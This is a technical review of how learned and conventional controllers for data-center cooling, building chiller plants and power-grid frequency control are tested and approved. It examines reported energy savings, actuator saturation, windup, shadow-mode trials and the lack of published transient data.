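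*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) shows the same problem with learned policies in a benchmark that simulates the liquid-cooling system of Frontier, a US supercomputer. In one experiment, a policy trained by soft actor-critic replaced the conventional control of the cooling towers only. Tower power fell from 237 to 208 kW, and the towers' reward, which counts only power, rose from 360 to 393. But the servers spent only 45 percent of the time in their temperature range, down from 77 percent. The separate reward for the server cabinets reflected this, but an engineer who checked only the towers would have approved a harmful controller.

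Naug and colleagues' best design also controlled coolant flow and valves and used a different learning method. It kept the servers in range 96 percent of the time with a tower power of 207 kW. They then copied a trained cabinet policy into a decision tree that people can read. The tree's reward was less than 2 percent below the original's, although its coolant temperature commands differed by 4.4 °C on average.

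### Saturation tests in the PID study

Mishra and colleagues compared hand-chosen PID gains with optimizer-tuned gains on a simulated robot joint while varying the joint's gain, speed, delay, sensor noise and actuator limits. Tuning cut the median absolute error from 0.687 to 0.470 and raised the median overshoot from 0 to 1 percent.

The hand-chosen gains produced zero overshoot partly because they moved the joint slowly. In a separate test without the variations, the same gains left the joint 5.8 percent short of its target after five seconds. An acceptance test that limits overshoot therefore also needs to limit settling time.

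The study also reports that the median share of time at a limit was zero with both sets of gains. This is hard to explain for the tuned gains, because their proportional gain of 10 alone produces a command of 10 at the start of a unit step, which is at or beyond every actuator limit in the study. Anyone approving a controller based on such a figure should ask for the command log and the results of the worst trials.

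Mishra and colleagues plot responses with and without back-calculation, an anti-windup method, rather than comparing recovery times. They warn that a tracking time that is too short can make the controller aggressive near the limit, while one that is too long slows recovery. In their tuning procedure, a short simulation before the full set of trials rejects gains that overshoot too far or keep the actuator saturated throughout. Together with a stability check, this removed 11.6 percent of randomly chosen gains.

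### From simulator to full control

| Stage | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Responses to every test, including dangerous ones | Errors in the simulator |
| Hardware bench | Real valve speed, sticking, delays and software faults | Heat loads and interactions of the full plant |
| Shadow mode | Wrong sensor connections, missed deadlines, implausible commands | What the commands would do to the plant |
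| Limited control | Overshoot, recovery and handover on a few units | Rare weather, and interactions between many units |
| Full control | Performance across the whole plant | Conditions that have not yet occurred |

Naug and colleagues plan to follow this order. They would train policies and develop safety limits in the simulator, then test both the policies and the simulator on a smaller physical cooling system. Next, they would run the policies in shadow mode in a real data center, then give them supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant before any wider use. When they published the plan, they had reached only the simulator stage, so their results are evidence only about a model of the Frontier supercomputer's cooling.

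Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier review in which only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings had applied it in a real building.

Shadow mode is safe because the policy's commands never reach the plant, but this also means it cannot test feedback. A policy that would oscillate because of delay can look sensible while the conventional controller keeps the room steady. A shadow controller with memory can also wind up, as a background fallback can, unless it tracks the executed command.

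Shadow mode still reveals faults. Ali and colleagues have run a fixed version of their valve policy in shadow on 104 hotel units since September 19, 2026. The policy gave bang-bang commands on a type of fan-coil unit that was missing from its training. These units' fans were off in 23 percent of control cycles, but the training data showed fans as always on. An energy meter also needed repair, so the team could not yet judge energy use.

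Their software can promote a unit from shadow to active mode after five hours if the predicted violation rate is below 40 percent, and it demotes a unit when the measured rate reaches 60 percent. Commands reach the valve only if the unit's registry entry also permits it. These thresholds are too loose to serve as approval criteria, because five hours may not include a hot afternoon and a controller could violate its limits more than half the time and stay in active mode.

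Limited control is the first stage that tests the policy's feedback on the real plant. Engineers can compare the policy with the conventional controller on alternating days, as in the trials at the Trane-served sites. They should also run the saturation tests with an artificial cap at this stage, while few units are at risk.

### Screening policies in a digital twin

Zhang and colleagues built the DCVerse platform, which uses a digital twin to help choose between policies. They modelled the cooling of a real data center and calibrated the model with plant records. They trained many policies in it, varying the learning method, its settings and the equipment each policy controlled, and discarded those that trained poorly, used too much energy or broke a limit. The servers' inlet air had to stay between 18 and 27 °C, with a relative humidity of 30 to 60 percent.

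In the digital twin, the best policy for the air handlers alone used 3.08 percent less energy than a conventional strategy. A policy that also set the chilled-water temperature saved 4.09 percent. Both stayed within the limits throughout. In operation, the framework would also simulate each proposed command, correct unsafe ones, and optionally consult an expert before sending the best command to the plant.

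These savings are predictions from the same model used to train the policies. Its average error for plant power was 1.86 percent, which is more than the difference between the two policies. Part of that error cancels when the policies are compared, but a policy that runs the plant in unusual ways can also score well because of flaws in the model that the calibration data did not reveal.

Actuator limits affect even energy estimates for steady operation. Jadhav and Liu (2026), in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center*, built another model of Frontier's cooling and calibrated it with 47,186 records taken ten minutes apart. They predicted a saving of 30.1 percent from optimizing water flow and supply temperature. Limits on how fast the equipment could change reduced the predicted saving to 27.8 percent. The model describes steady operation, so it suits energy estimates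 but cannot test for overshoot or windup.

A twin with the wrong actuator limit may show no windup even when the real plant would. Suppose that in the worked test above, the twin's valve can deliver 25 percent more cooling than the real one. The PI command peaks at 1.244, just below the twin's limit of 1.25, so the valve never saturates. The room gets at most 0.9 °C too warm, and controllers with and without anti-windup give identical results. On the real plant, the controller without anti-windup would overcool the room for hours.

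A twin can match past data perfectly and still contain this error, because normal operation may never reach the limit. Engineers should measure how much cooling the real valve provides when fully open and how fast it moves, and enter both in the twin. They should also check that the twin responds in the right direction. In the simulator that Ali and colleagues later abandoned, opening the valve wrongly lowered energy use on 26 of 45 units until they added a correction.

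### Approval and retesting

CISA's guidance shows how to set success criteria before adopting an AI system, using a fictional maintenance project that must cut downtime by 25 percent. For a cooling controller, the criteria could include a maximum recovery time, no time steps at a limit after the error changes sign except those the valve needs to close, and no avoidable violation in any run. The conventional controller should go through the same tests, because the learned one must at least match it.

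Approval for full control should require four kinds of evidence:

- The exact version going into service passed the whole sequence in a simulator with measured actuator limits.
- Bench tests confirmed the delays, actuator speed and handovers.
- Shadow mode covered the normal range of loads, including periods at a limit.
- Limited control included at least one saturation and release on the real plant.

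A controller can pass its safety tests long before anyone knows whether it saves energy. Ali and colleagues estimate that their planned trial would need about four weeks to measure a 10 percent saving and about four months to measure a 5 percent saving. Even then, the uncertainty would be half the saving, at 68 percent confidence.

Approval applies only to the tested combination of policy, plant and limits. When Naug and colleagues applied their best policy to a simulated plant with 15 server cabinets instead of the five used in training, the servers' time in range fell to 86 percent. The towers also used 2 percent more power than under conventional control.

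| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Retrained policy, or a copy in another form | The whole sequence in the simulator, then handover and limited control |
| New valve, pump or coil | Measurement of its limits and speed, then saturation, release, slow actuator and delay |
| New position limit, rate limit or safety filter | Saturation and release, with a check that anti-windup receives the final command |
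| New or relocated sensor | Frozen and biased sensor, delay |
| New control interval or network | Delay and handover |
| Heat load beyond the tested range | Saturation and release at the new load |

A controller that retrains every night needs automatic tests. Ali and colleagues score each new candidate on recorded Sundays kept out of training, measuring how far its commands differ from the recorded ones, how often they reach a limit, and how accurate the critic is. But a candidate could pass these checks and still overshoot. A simple model with the measured gain, delay and valve limits would be enough to run a saturation-and-release test each night.

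Small nightly changes can also add up, so each candidate should be close to the last fully tested policy as well as to the previous night's. Ali and colleagues, in their current trial, require the median command to stay within 5 percentage points of the original policy's over four weeks. A median still allows large differences in rare conditions, such as a valve at its limit, so those conditions need a separate comparison.

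## The record in data-center and building cooling

Learned controllers have advised or run live cooling systems since 2016, with reported savings of 6 to 40 percent. Their developers have published much more about energy than about control quality, and none has given a figure for overshoot or for the share of time actuators spent at their limits.

### Google's advice system

Google's first system only advised human operators. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes three groups of neural networks trained on records from thousands of sensors. One group predicted the site's future energy efficiency. The other two predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so the system could avoid recommendations that would break a limit. Gao recalls in a Sequoia Capital podcast interview, *Phaidra’s Jim Gao on Building the Fourth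 Industrial Revolution with Reinforcement Learning*, that operators checked their email about every 15 minutes for recommendations and entered them by hand. The pilot covered a couple of data centers and kept the operators' existing limits, including those on how quickly a chiller may switch on or off.

The system reduced cooling energy by 40 percent, which cut the site's total overhead by 15 percent. Overhead here means all the energy that doesn't go to the computing equipment. If a data center uses 12 units of overhead for every 100 units of computing, a 15 percent cut saves 1.8 units, or 1.6 percent of the site's total energy.

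Evans and Gao support the claim with a graph of one "typical day of testing". According to DeepMind (2016), the ratio of total energy to computing energy dropped sharply when the recommendations were on and jumped to a higher, more volatile level when they were off. The graph shows the only transient published for the system, and it plots this ratio rather than temperature. A single day of data also can't show how the saving varies with weather or server load.

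Jadhav and Liu write that the 40 percent claim drew criticism for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. They attribute this criticism to *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, but that paper contains no such criticism and cites the result as a successful demonstration. The criticism is still fair, because Evans and Gao's post gives too few details for anyone to repeat the test, though they promised a publication with more.

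### Automatic control from 2018

Google's next system sent its commands directly to the plant. It read the sensors every five minutes, predicted the results of many possible commands, and chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use among those that met the safety limits (Gamble and Gao, 2018, *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*).

The control system had eight safeguards. It discarded commands whose results it could not predict with confidence and checked the rest against the operators' limits. A local controller then checked the chosen command against its own limits. The cloud software stayed in constant contact with the plant, and a monitor looked for violations. After a violation, the plant automatically moved to a neutral state, and the transfer was smooth to prevent sudden changes. Conventional rules served as a backup, and operators could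 override the system at any time.

Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, which reduced the savings. A controller with memory can wind up against the edge of that range.

Compared with performance before the system took over, energy per unit of cooling improved by 12 percent at launch and by about 30 percent nine months later. The published curve is a trailing twelve-month average, so it can't show a temperature excursion that lasts an hour. Gamble and Gao don't report how often the plant went to its neutral state or how smooth those transfers were.

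Sources disagree about whether Google's systems count as reinforcement learning. Irpan's 2018 essay on the limits of deep reinforcement learning lists the data-center project as one of only two production uses found in a search. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out unless a public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control. Gao calls it reinforcement learning. The best evidence for Gao's view is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), a paper by staff of DeepMind, Google and Trane that describes its reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the 2018 system.

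The labels "predictive control" and "reinforcement learning" can both fit the same controller. Predicting the result of each possible command and choosing the best is a simple form of predictive control. If the controller also retrains regularly on the results of its own choices, it is doing a form of reinforcement learning. For someone approving such a controller, the label matters less than how far ahead it predicts and whether any stored value can grow during saturation.

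### Coordinating air handlers on a server floor

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* covers a different part of Google's cooling: the fans and water valves of several dozen air-handling units on one server floor. Each unit had its own PID controller. The controllers worked independently and could settle into a state where some units did little while others ran at full capacity.

Small sensor differences are one possible cause. If two fans regulate the pressure in the same aisle, but one sensor reads slightly low and the other slightly high, integral action keeps speeding up one fan and slowing down the other. The two errors can't both be zero, so the fans settle only when one reaches a limit.

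This imbalance wastes energy because fan power rises roughly with the cube of speed. One fan at 100 percent speed and another at 20 percent together use 1.008 times one fan's full power. Two fans at 60 percent move about the same amount of air but use 0.432 times one fan's full power. Google already had a supervisory program that rebalanced the units by rules of thumb.

The learned controller commanded all the fans and valves together. To collect data for its model, it first changed each command at random for three hours, within a range that past operation had shown to be safe. The team also capped the change in each 30-second step, because large changes can wear out the hardware. The controller then planned its commands under the same limits.

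A model trained on three hours of exploration data was better than one trained on a week of records from PID controllers. The PID controllers had kept the outgoing air a fixed number of degrees warmer than the incoming water, so a model could learn that relationship instead of the effect of the valves. The controller based on the PID records had the largest steady-state error and cost 7 percent more to run.

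The paper includes a plot of a run in which the temperature setpoint changed. It reports that temperatures moved to the new value quickly and "with little overshoot", but gives no figure. The comparison with PID control concerns cost:

| Incoming water | Server load | Cost, PID | Cost, learned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 95.3 | 106.4 | +12% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Up to 70% | 107.9 | 104.9 | −3% |
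| Up to 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 170.3 | 130.5 | −23% |
| Above 20.5 °C | Above 70% | 187.8 | 128.7 | −31% |
| All conditions | All loads | 142.2 | 116.7 | −18% |

The cost in this table is a quadratic function that the learned controller was designed to minimize, so the comparison favors that controller. Jadhav and Liu cite the overall difference as a 17.9 percent cost reduction, but the saving in dollars was smaller, at 6 percent when the learned controller regulated the same quantities as the PID controllers and about 9 percent when it directly regulated the air temperature in front of the servers. They also compared one day of learned control with a week of PID control.

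The cost figures include only moments when temperature and pressure were both close to their setpoints, about 74 percent of the data for each controller. The learned controller therefore stayed near its setpoints about as often as the PID controllers did, although the PID controllers held the temperature more tightly. The cost comparison excludes the other 26 percent, which contains the large deviations, including any serious overshoot.

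### The Trane trials

Luo and colleagues tested a learned controller at two sites served by Trane: a university chiller plant that cooled several buildings, and a commercial building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. These sites were a harder test of control than Google's data centers, which have a fairly stable load, because cooling demand in such buildings changes with occupancy.

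The learned controller chose 12 values, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps. Conventional loops then followed the temperature and flow setpoints. Every five minutes, the software went through four steps:

1. Generate up to about 100,000 combinations of commands that meet all 59 constraints on commands.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict energy use and 24 constrained measurements over the next 15 minutes.
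3. Discard any combination predicted to break a limit, with a margin that grows when the ten networks disagree.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a penalty for disagreement. In 5 percent of cases, try a promising but uncertain one instead.

The building management system then checked the chosen commands again and could change them. The networks retrained every day on the plant's data.

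Most of the new commands were small steps from the previous ones, so the setpoint could drift to a value the equipment couldn't reach, as it can with any controller that changes a setpoint step by step. Fixed ranges limited how far it could drift. At one site, the chilled-water setpoint had to stay between 40 and 52 °F (4.4 and 11.1 °C). Luo and colleagues don't report whether setpoints drifted within that range while a chiller was at full capacity.

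### Chiller cycling

Each chiller was allowed to switch on and off at most once every two hours. Before turning one off, the controller had to predict whether the remaining chillers could handle the load for the next two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules, based on expert advice and past data, to set the number of chillers instead of leaving that decision to the networks.

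The number of chillers running has a large effect on energy use. At a load of 200 tons (about 700 kW of cooling) in one range of weather, two chillers used more power than one, but at 800 tons they used less. Switching too late wastes energy, and switching off too early can leave the building short of cooling until the chiller is allowed to restart.

Chiller rotation was even slower, because the order in which the chillers start can change only every few weeks and their running hours have to balance over a similar period. Luo and colleagues left this decision out of the trials. The trials are therefore evidence that hand-written rules can handle slow switching decisions alongside a learned controller, but not that a learned controller can make those decisions itself.

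### When no command was allowed

Sometimes no action available to the controller satisfied all the constraints. Facility managers could easily tell whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some rules also depended on values that the managers could change later.

For example, suppose the chilled-water setpoint has to be at least 44 °F and also at least 2 °F below an adjustable value. If a manager lowers that value from 47 to 45 °F, no setpoint satisfies both rules.

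Luo and colleagues found such conflicts by tracing how each rule had reduced the list of combinations. They also compared the learned controller's choices with the conventional controller's. Several times, the conventional controller had used commands that the learned controller could not use under the new rules, so the team and Trane relaxed those rules. Some limits on measurements were so tight that both controllers broke them.

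The conventional controller took over automatically when the list was empty or a violation exceeded the tolerated amount. Either Trane or the development team could also switch to it manually. After any handover, an operator had to flip a switch to restore the learned controller. This manual step prevented rapid switching between the two controllers, but it also meant waiting for a person after every fault.

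An overloaded plant could also leave the list empty. If the chillers can't keep the water below its limit even at full capacity, the networks should predict a violation for every combination. The conventional controller would then take over when the plant had no spare capacity, which is when a wound-up loop in that controller would do the most harm. Luo and colleagues don't report whether this happened, or how often the conventional controller took over for any reason.

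### A learned correction for a biased sensor

The learned controller also compensated for a sensor error without any integral action. The supply water had an upper limit of 45 °F, measured by the main sensor. At one point, a chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher than the main sensor, so setting the chiller to 45 °F produced water at 43 °F by the main sensor. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which still met the limit.

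This correction depends on the bias staying the same. If a technician recalibrates the chiller's sensor, a setpoint of 47 °F produces water at 47 °F, which is 2 °F above the limit. An integrator that compares the main reading with its target would begin to correct this at once, but the networks need new data. A month of operation provides about 10,000 examples and a day about 300, so daily retraining might adapt slowly. Luo and colleagues saw such calibration jumps in their data, so engineers should check a learned controller after every recalibration.

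### The energy comparison

The learned controller used 9 percent less energy than the conventional one at one site and 13 percent less at the other. Trane had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the savings over an untuned one would probably be larger. The learned controller met most limits about as often as the conventional one.

Savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load. Luo and colleagues suggest that the controller has fewer options when equipment is near full capacity. At moderate load, for example, it can run the cooling towers harder so that the chillers use less power, but it can't do this when the towers and chillers are all close to their maximum. Saturation therefore reduces the benefit of a learned controller as well as making temperature harder to control.

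The server-floor results showed the opposite pattern, with the largest savings at high load. The PID controllers there distributed work badly between units, and because fan power rises with the cube of fan speed, the imbalance wasted the most energy when the fans ran fast. The two findings are compatible because the learned controller could still shift work to idle units, which would have been impossible if every unit had been at its maximum.

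The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues compared hours with similar outdoor temperature and load, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. A building stores heat and cold, so those hours partly reflect the previous controller's decisions. In this reference's example cooling process, with five-minute steps, 8 percent of an initial temperature difference remains after two hours, so the cutoff is reasonable for an energy comparison. But it excludes the period when a poor handover or a wound-up controller would do the most damage.

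The team could not measure how much each of its fixes contributed. One fix was to train only on data from the learned controller, because the conventional controller's commands varied so little that models trained on its records often predicted energy use from the weather and load alone. Testing this fix separately would have required running two versions of the controller under similar conditions for long enough to average out changes in weather, load and equipment. The paper lists eight fixes, and at three months each, separate tests would have taken two years at one site. The team had no accurate simulator to use instead.

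### Learning from logs in a commercial data center

Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a longer deployment at a commercial data center in China. Their policy directly set the fan speed and valve opening of each air-cooling unit. They trained it only on existing records, 20 months from one server room and 15 months from another, without a simulator or random exploration on the plant.

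The reward penalizes the cube of fan speed, the valve opening, and temperatures near or above their limits. Penalizing temperatures before they reach the limit encourages the policy to keep a margin. In tests on a small 22-server installation, multiplying the weight on the temperature penalty by 5 or 10 changed energy use only slightly.

The operator first allowed the policy to control 4 units in each room, then 6, and finally all 10 or 11. The policy produced an output every five minutes, and each executed command was the average of the last five outputs. If the policy's output jumps from a valve opening of 20 percent to 80 percent and stays there, the valve moves to 32, 44, 56, 68 and then 80 percent, with the last move 20 minutes after the first. Averaging also limits each change to 20 percentage points.

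This filter holds only four past outputs, so it can't accumulate anything for long. In the example process, it makes the memoryless policy u = r + 2(r − y) overshoot by only about 1 percent. The extra lag could do more harm on a process with its own long delay. Zhan and colleagues' list of policy inputs doesn't include past commands, so the policy may have no information about how far the filter has moved the valve.

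Zhan and colleagues observed no temperature violations in more than 2,000 hours of operation. That is encouraging, but in a comparison of two 14-day periods, both the policy and the PID controllers kept the air in front of the servers below the 25 °C limit. The policy produced more even temperatures behind the servers, where readings clustered around 30 °C, compared with around 29 and 31.5 °C under PID control.

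The closest thing to a disturbance test came when the load on one server rack dropped sharply and later rose again. A unit under PID control kept its fan speed constant and barely moved its valve, while a unit under the learned policy adjusted both promptly. However, the two units were cooling the same room at the same time, so the learned unit's response may have reduced the need for the PID unit to act. The two units may also have faced different temperature changes. The traces give no recovery time, and neither unit had to recover from saturation.

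Zhan and colleagues also suggest that frequent overshoot under PID control wasted energy, which would partly explain their savings. This is plausible, and their two-day traces include a short period when fan speed and valve opening changed drastically under PID control. But they don't measure overshoot for either controller, so the data can't show how much of the saving comes from better control.

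The reported savings of 14 to 21 percent are reductions in the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy to the servers' energy. In the first room, this ratio fell from about 4.3 to 3.4 percent, so the saving equaled about 1 percent of the servers' energy. The ratio excludes the chillers. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in water temperature or pump speed upstream, but they don't report chiller power.

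The best results come from autumn runs of about one and two days with every unit under learned control, while the PID figures come from May. The ratio also fell when the policy took over from PID control during the autumn tests, so the season doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Meta's airflow setpoints

Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a pilot that began in 2021. The policy sets only the airflow that the supply fans should deliver. Conventional loops still run the fans and control temperature and humidity. Previously, Meta's building management system used a simple rule to calculate the airflow from a few measurements.

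Meta trained the policy in a physics-based simulator to avoid experiments on a live site. Meta (2022) tested the simulator against 24 random days and found an average error of 1.3 °F (0.7 °C) in supply air temperature. An average temperature error doesn't show how well the simulator reproduces fan speed or the fans' behavior at full output, so it can't rule out overshoot.

Meta's pilot reduced fan energy by 20 percent and water use by 4 percent on average. Fan power varies with the cube of airflow, so a 7 percent reduction in airflow is enough to save 20 percent of fan energy. Meta published one week of airflow setpoints next to those of the old rule, and a temperature profile that stayed within specification. It didn't publish overshoot figures or report whether the fans reached a limit.

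According to Meta's *Closed loop cooling explained* (2026), the company has since extended the method to its air-cooled data centers. The article repeats the savings reported for the pilot but gives no results from the wider rollout. Most of Meta's newest AI data centers use liquid cooling, so results from airflow control may not apply to them.

### Other building results reported in 2026

Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a field test by Silvestri and colleagues in which a learned policy controlled a building's thermally activated system, which cools rooms through the building's structure. Over a two-month cooling season, the policy improved temperature control by 68 percent compared with the best rule-based controller, without using more energy. Field results on temperature are rare, but a single percentage doesn't show whether the policy reduced overshoot, steady-state error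 or both. In simulation, the policy controlled temperature as well as an ideal model-predictive controller but used 29 percent more energy.

Ali and colleagues have published live measurements for their hotel valve controller, but it still runs only in shadow mode. Its software keeps each new command within 10 percentage points of the last executed command, whichever controller issued that command, so a full valve stroke takes at least 50 minutes. Calculating the limit from the executed command also prevents the limit itself from winding up.

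In shadow mode, however, the existing controller's commands are the ones carried out, so the limit should keep the logged advice within 10 points of that controller's last command. This can make the policy look more cautious than it would be if it were in control. Engineers who review the logs should also look at the policy's output before the limit is applied.

Ali and colleagues set a saturation target in advance of fewer than 10 percent of commands at a limit over four weeks. They have not published the interim results. The target counts commands at a limit whether they result from windup or from a hot room that needs the valve fully open.

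### Energy savings and missing transients

| System | What the saving refers to | Compared with | Published evidence on transients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2016 | 40% of cooling energy | The same site without the advice | One day of energy efficiency |
| Google, 2018 | About 30% of energy per unit of cooling | Earlier performance | None |
| Google server floor | 6–9% of the air handlers' power and water cost | PID control on other days | One setpoint change, without an overshoot figure |
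| Trane sites | 9% and 13% of chiller-plant energy | Conventional control on alternate days | None, and the comparison excludes two hours after each handover |
| Zhan and colleagues | 14–21% of air-unit energy per unit of server energy | PID control at similar server loads | Two-day traces and one sharp load change |
| Meta | 20% of supply-fan energy | The previous airflow rule | One week of setpoints and a temperature profile |

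The percentages refer to different equipment, so they can't be used to rank the controllers. A 9 percent saving on a chiller plant can be more energy than a 20 percent saving on fans. Ullah and colleagues found the same problem in the wider literature, where the reported savings of four families of methods overlapped almost completely.

The Trane comparison provides the strongest evidence of the six on energy use, because the controllers alternated daily and the analysis accounted for weather and load. It provides less evidence about saturation, since the three-month trials fell between the cooler and warmer seasons and may have included few hours with the whole plant at its limit.

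For all six systems, the developers don't report how large any overshoot was, how long actuators stayed at a limit, or how long recovery from saturation took. They also don't report the number of unplanned switches to the fallback controller or the temperatures that followed.

Some of this could probably come from existing records. Three months of daily alternation gives about 90 handovers per site, or fewer if testing paused. Luo and colleagues removed the two hours of data after each handover, and those data would show how far temperatures moved and how long they took to settle. The discarded 26 percent of the server-floor data could show how often the learned and PID controllers missed their setpoints, and by how much.

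## The record in power grids

Learned controllers for power grids have stronger stability proofs than learned controllers for cooling plants, but much less field evidence. Almost all published results come from simulation. One important proof still holds when the equipment reaches its power limits, but it covers only controllers without memory. Later designs add integral action, but their proofs mostly omit these limits.

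### Frequency, voltage and their limits

An alternating-current grid runs at a nominal frequency of 50 or 60 Hz. When consumers draw more power than the power plants supply, the spinning generators make up the difference from their kinetic energy and slow down, so the frequency falls. Controllers stop the fall by raising power output. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Frequency Control* (Jiang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) describes three layers of control. Primary control stabilizes the frequency within about 20 seconds. Secondary control restores the nominal value over 30 seconds to 10 minutes, and tertiary control then finds the cheapest way to share the load between plants.

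Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices that produce alternating current. An inverter can change its power output almost instantly, but it has no heavy rotor to slow a fall in grid frequency. As inverters replace conventional generators, the frequency changes faster and controllers have less time to respond.

Voltage is a more local problem. Operators control it mainly with reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields of equipment but delivers no net energy. Injecting reactive power at a point in the network raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

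| Equipment | Limit | Effect on a controller |
|---|---|---|
| Inverter | Combined active and reactive power | More active power leaves less room for reactive power |
| Battery | Stored energy | An empty battery can't discharge, whatever its inverter could deliver |
| Generator | Ramp rate | Output lags behind the command |
| Transformer with adjustable taps | Fixed voltage steps and slow mechanical movement | Voltage can't be set exactly, and each change causes wear |

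An inverter with rating s must keep its active power p and reactive power q within p² + q² ≤ s². A 10 MVA inverter producing 8 MW of active power has 6 Mvar of reactive power available, but only 3.1 Mvar at 9.5 MW. On lines with a lot of solar power, the voltage is often highest around noon, when the inverters have the least capacity left to lower it. The limit is hard because exceeding it can overheat the inverter's semiconductors, as *Grid-Forming Control with Assignable Voltage Regulation Guarantees and Safety-Critical Current Limiting* (2026) notes.

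The policy in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Microgrid Voltage Regulation* (2025) commands reactive power as a share of each inverter's maximum. If the software recalculates that maximum as solar output changes, a command of 50 percent means 3 Mvar in the first case above and 1.6 Mvar in the second. The log should therefore record the reactive power itself.

Ramp rates depend on the type of plant. *Grid Integration of Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage* (2026) assigns low rates to nuclear and coal plants, moderate rates to combined-cycle gas plants, and high rates to gas plants that run only at peak demand. *Distributed Automatic Generation Control subject to Ramp-Rate-Limits* (2025) states that a linear control scheme designed without these limits may not converge, because real generators can't follow its commands.

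### A stability proof that includes saturation

Conventional primary control uses droop, which changes power in proportion to the frequency deviation. With a droop of 80 MW per hertz, an inverter cuts its output by 8 MW when the frequency is 0.1 Hz too high. Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, replace this straight line with a small neural network at each inverter. The network's input is the local frequency deviation ω, and its output u is the amount by which the inverter cuts its power. They impose two conditions:

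- u never falls as ω rises
- u is zero when ω is zero

The stability proof rests on the first condition. The second keeps the inverter from acting when the frequency is normal.

For a grid with a single shared frequency, the argument takes only a few lines. The frequency follows

M dω/dt = P − Dω − u(ω)

where M is the inertia, P is the power surplus (negative for a shortage), and D is the response of conventional generators and loads to frequency. Let ω* be the deviation at which everything balances. The quantity V = ½M(ω − ω*)² measures the distance from that point, and its rate of change is

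dV/dt = −D(ω − ω*)² − (ω − ω*)(u(ω) − u(ω*))

If u never falls as ω rises, the two brackets in the last term never have opposite signs, so that term can't increase V. The first term reduces V until the frequency reaches ω*. Engineers call a quantity that always decreases in this way a Lyapunov function. The full proof covers many connected generators and adds terms for the phase angles between them. It requires that the angles between directly connected points stay below 90 degrees and that the lines can carry the power.

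Clipping u at the inverter's limits flattens the ends of the curve but doesn't make them fall, so the condition still holds. At a limit, the last term can be zero, but the conventional response D keeps reducing V, so the system remains stable even when every inverter is saturated.

The proof doesn't guarantee that the frequency settles at an acceptable value. Suppose D is 20 MW per hertz and the inverters add 80 MW per hertz, up to a limit of 10 MW. If the grid loses 8 MW of generation, the frequency settles 0.08 Hz low. If it loses 20 MW, the frequency settles 0.5 Hz low, compared with 0.2 Hz if the inverters had no limit. The grid is stable in both cases, but the larger deviation could trigger protective disconnections.

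Cui and colleagues guarantee the first condition by building the network as a sum of ramps that switch on one after another as the deviation grows. Suppose ramps with weights of 30, −20 and 50 MW per hertz start at 0, 0.1 and 0.3 Hz. The curve's slope is the running total of the weights, so it is 30, then 10, then 60 MW per hertz. A weight can be negative as long as the running total is not. The software computes each weight as the difference between two nonnegative numbers in a way that keeps the total from becoming negative during training.

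### Results against unconstrained policies

Cui and colleagues tested the design on a simulated New England grid with 10 generators and 39 connection points. They also trained an ordinary network without the two conditions. Its training loss leveled off normally, but when they ran it in the simulator, the frequency oscillated violently. They attribute the oscillation to the finite number of trajectories that training can check. Each trajectory was also only two seconds long, so an oscillation that grows slowly would have added little to the loss.

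The constrained network's average loss was 11.4 percent lower than that of droop control with optimized slopes. The loss combined the largest frequency deviation with the control effort. After a sudden load increase, the network and droop control allowed about the same peak deviation, but the network used much less inverter power.

The results don't show how often the inverters reached their limits, so the tests provide little evidence about performance during saturation. The proof also assumes that each inverter measures the frequency and responds instantly. The controller remained stable in simulations that included more detailed generators and the inverters' frequency measurement. Longer communication or actuator delays would need separate tests, because a rule that is stable without delay can oscillate with it, as the memoryless cooling policy did.

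### Integral action and windup

A memoryless controller can't wind up in operation, but it leaves a steady-state error. In simulations reported in *Leveraging Predictions in Power System Frequency Control* (2023), linear droop control left the frequency off its nominal value, while an adaptive controller with a similar neural network restored it.

Neural PI controllers remove the error with a stored term. With e as the nominal frequency minus the measured one, the commanded increase in power is

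v = f(e) + g(s), where ds/dt = e

The learned curves f and g replace the fixed gains in an ordinary PI controller. *Structured Neural-PI Control for Networked Systems* (2022) requires both curves to rise everywhere with at least some minimum slope. In *Structured Neural-PI Control with End-to-End Stability and Output Tracking Guarantees* (2023), Cui, Jiang and colleagues extend the idea to controllers with several connected inputs and outputs. They prove that the measurement settles exactly at its setpoint if two conditions hold. The system must have a feasible equilibrium, meaning a state in which the available power can balance the load, and the process must be passive, which roughly means that it can't release more energy than it has received. Their analysis ignores measurement noise.

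In their grid simulations, the frequency returned to 60 Hz whether all, half or none of the controllers could communicate. Communication mainly reduced the cost of holding it there. They report that transient costs in their grid and vehicle experiments were at least 30 percent lower than with the best linear controllers.

Their experiment with a line of 20 vehicles also shows how an unconstrained network can pass a short test. They trained the network on six-second runs, and in a longer run the speeds looked stable for about ten seconds and then diverged. An acceptance test should therefore last several times longer than the training runs.

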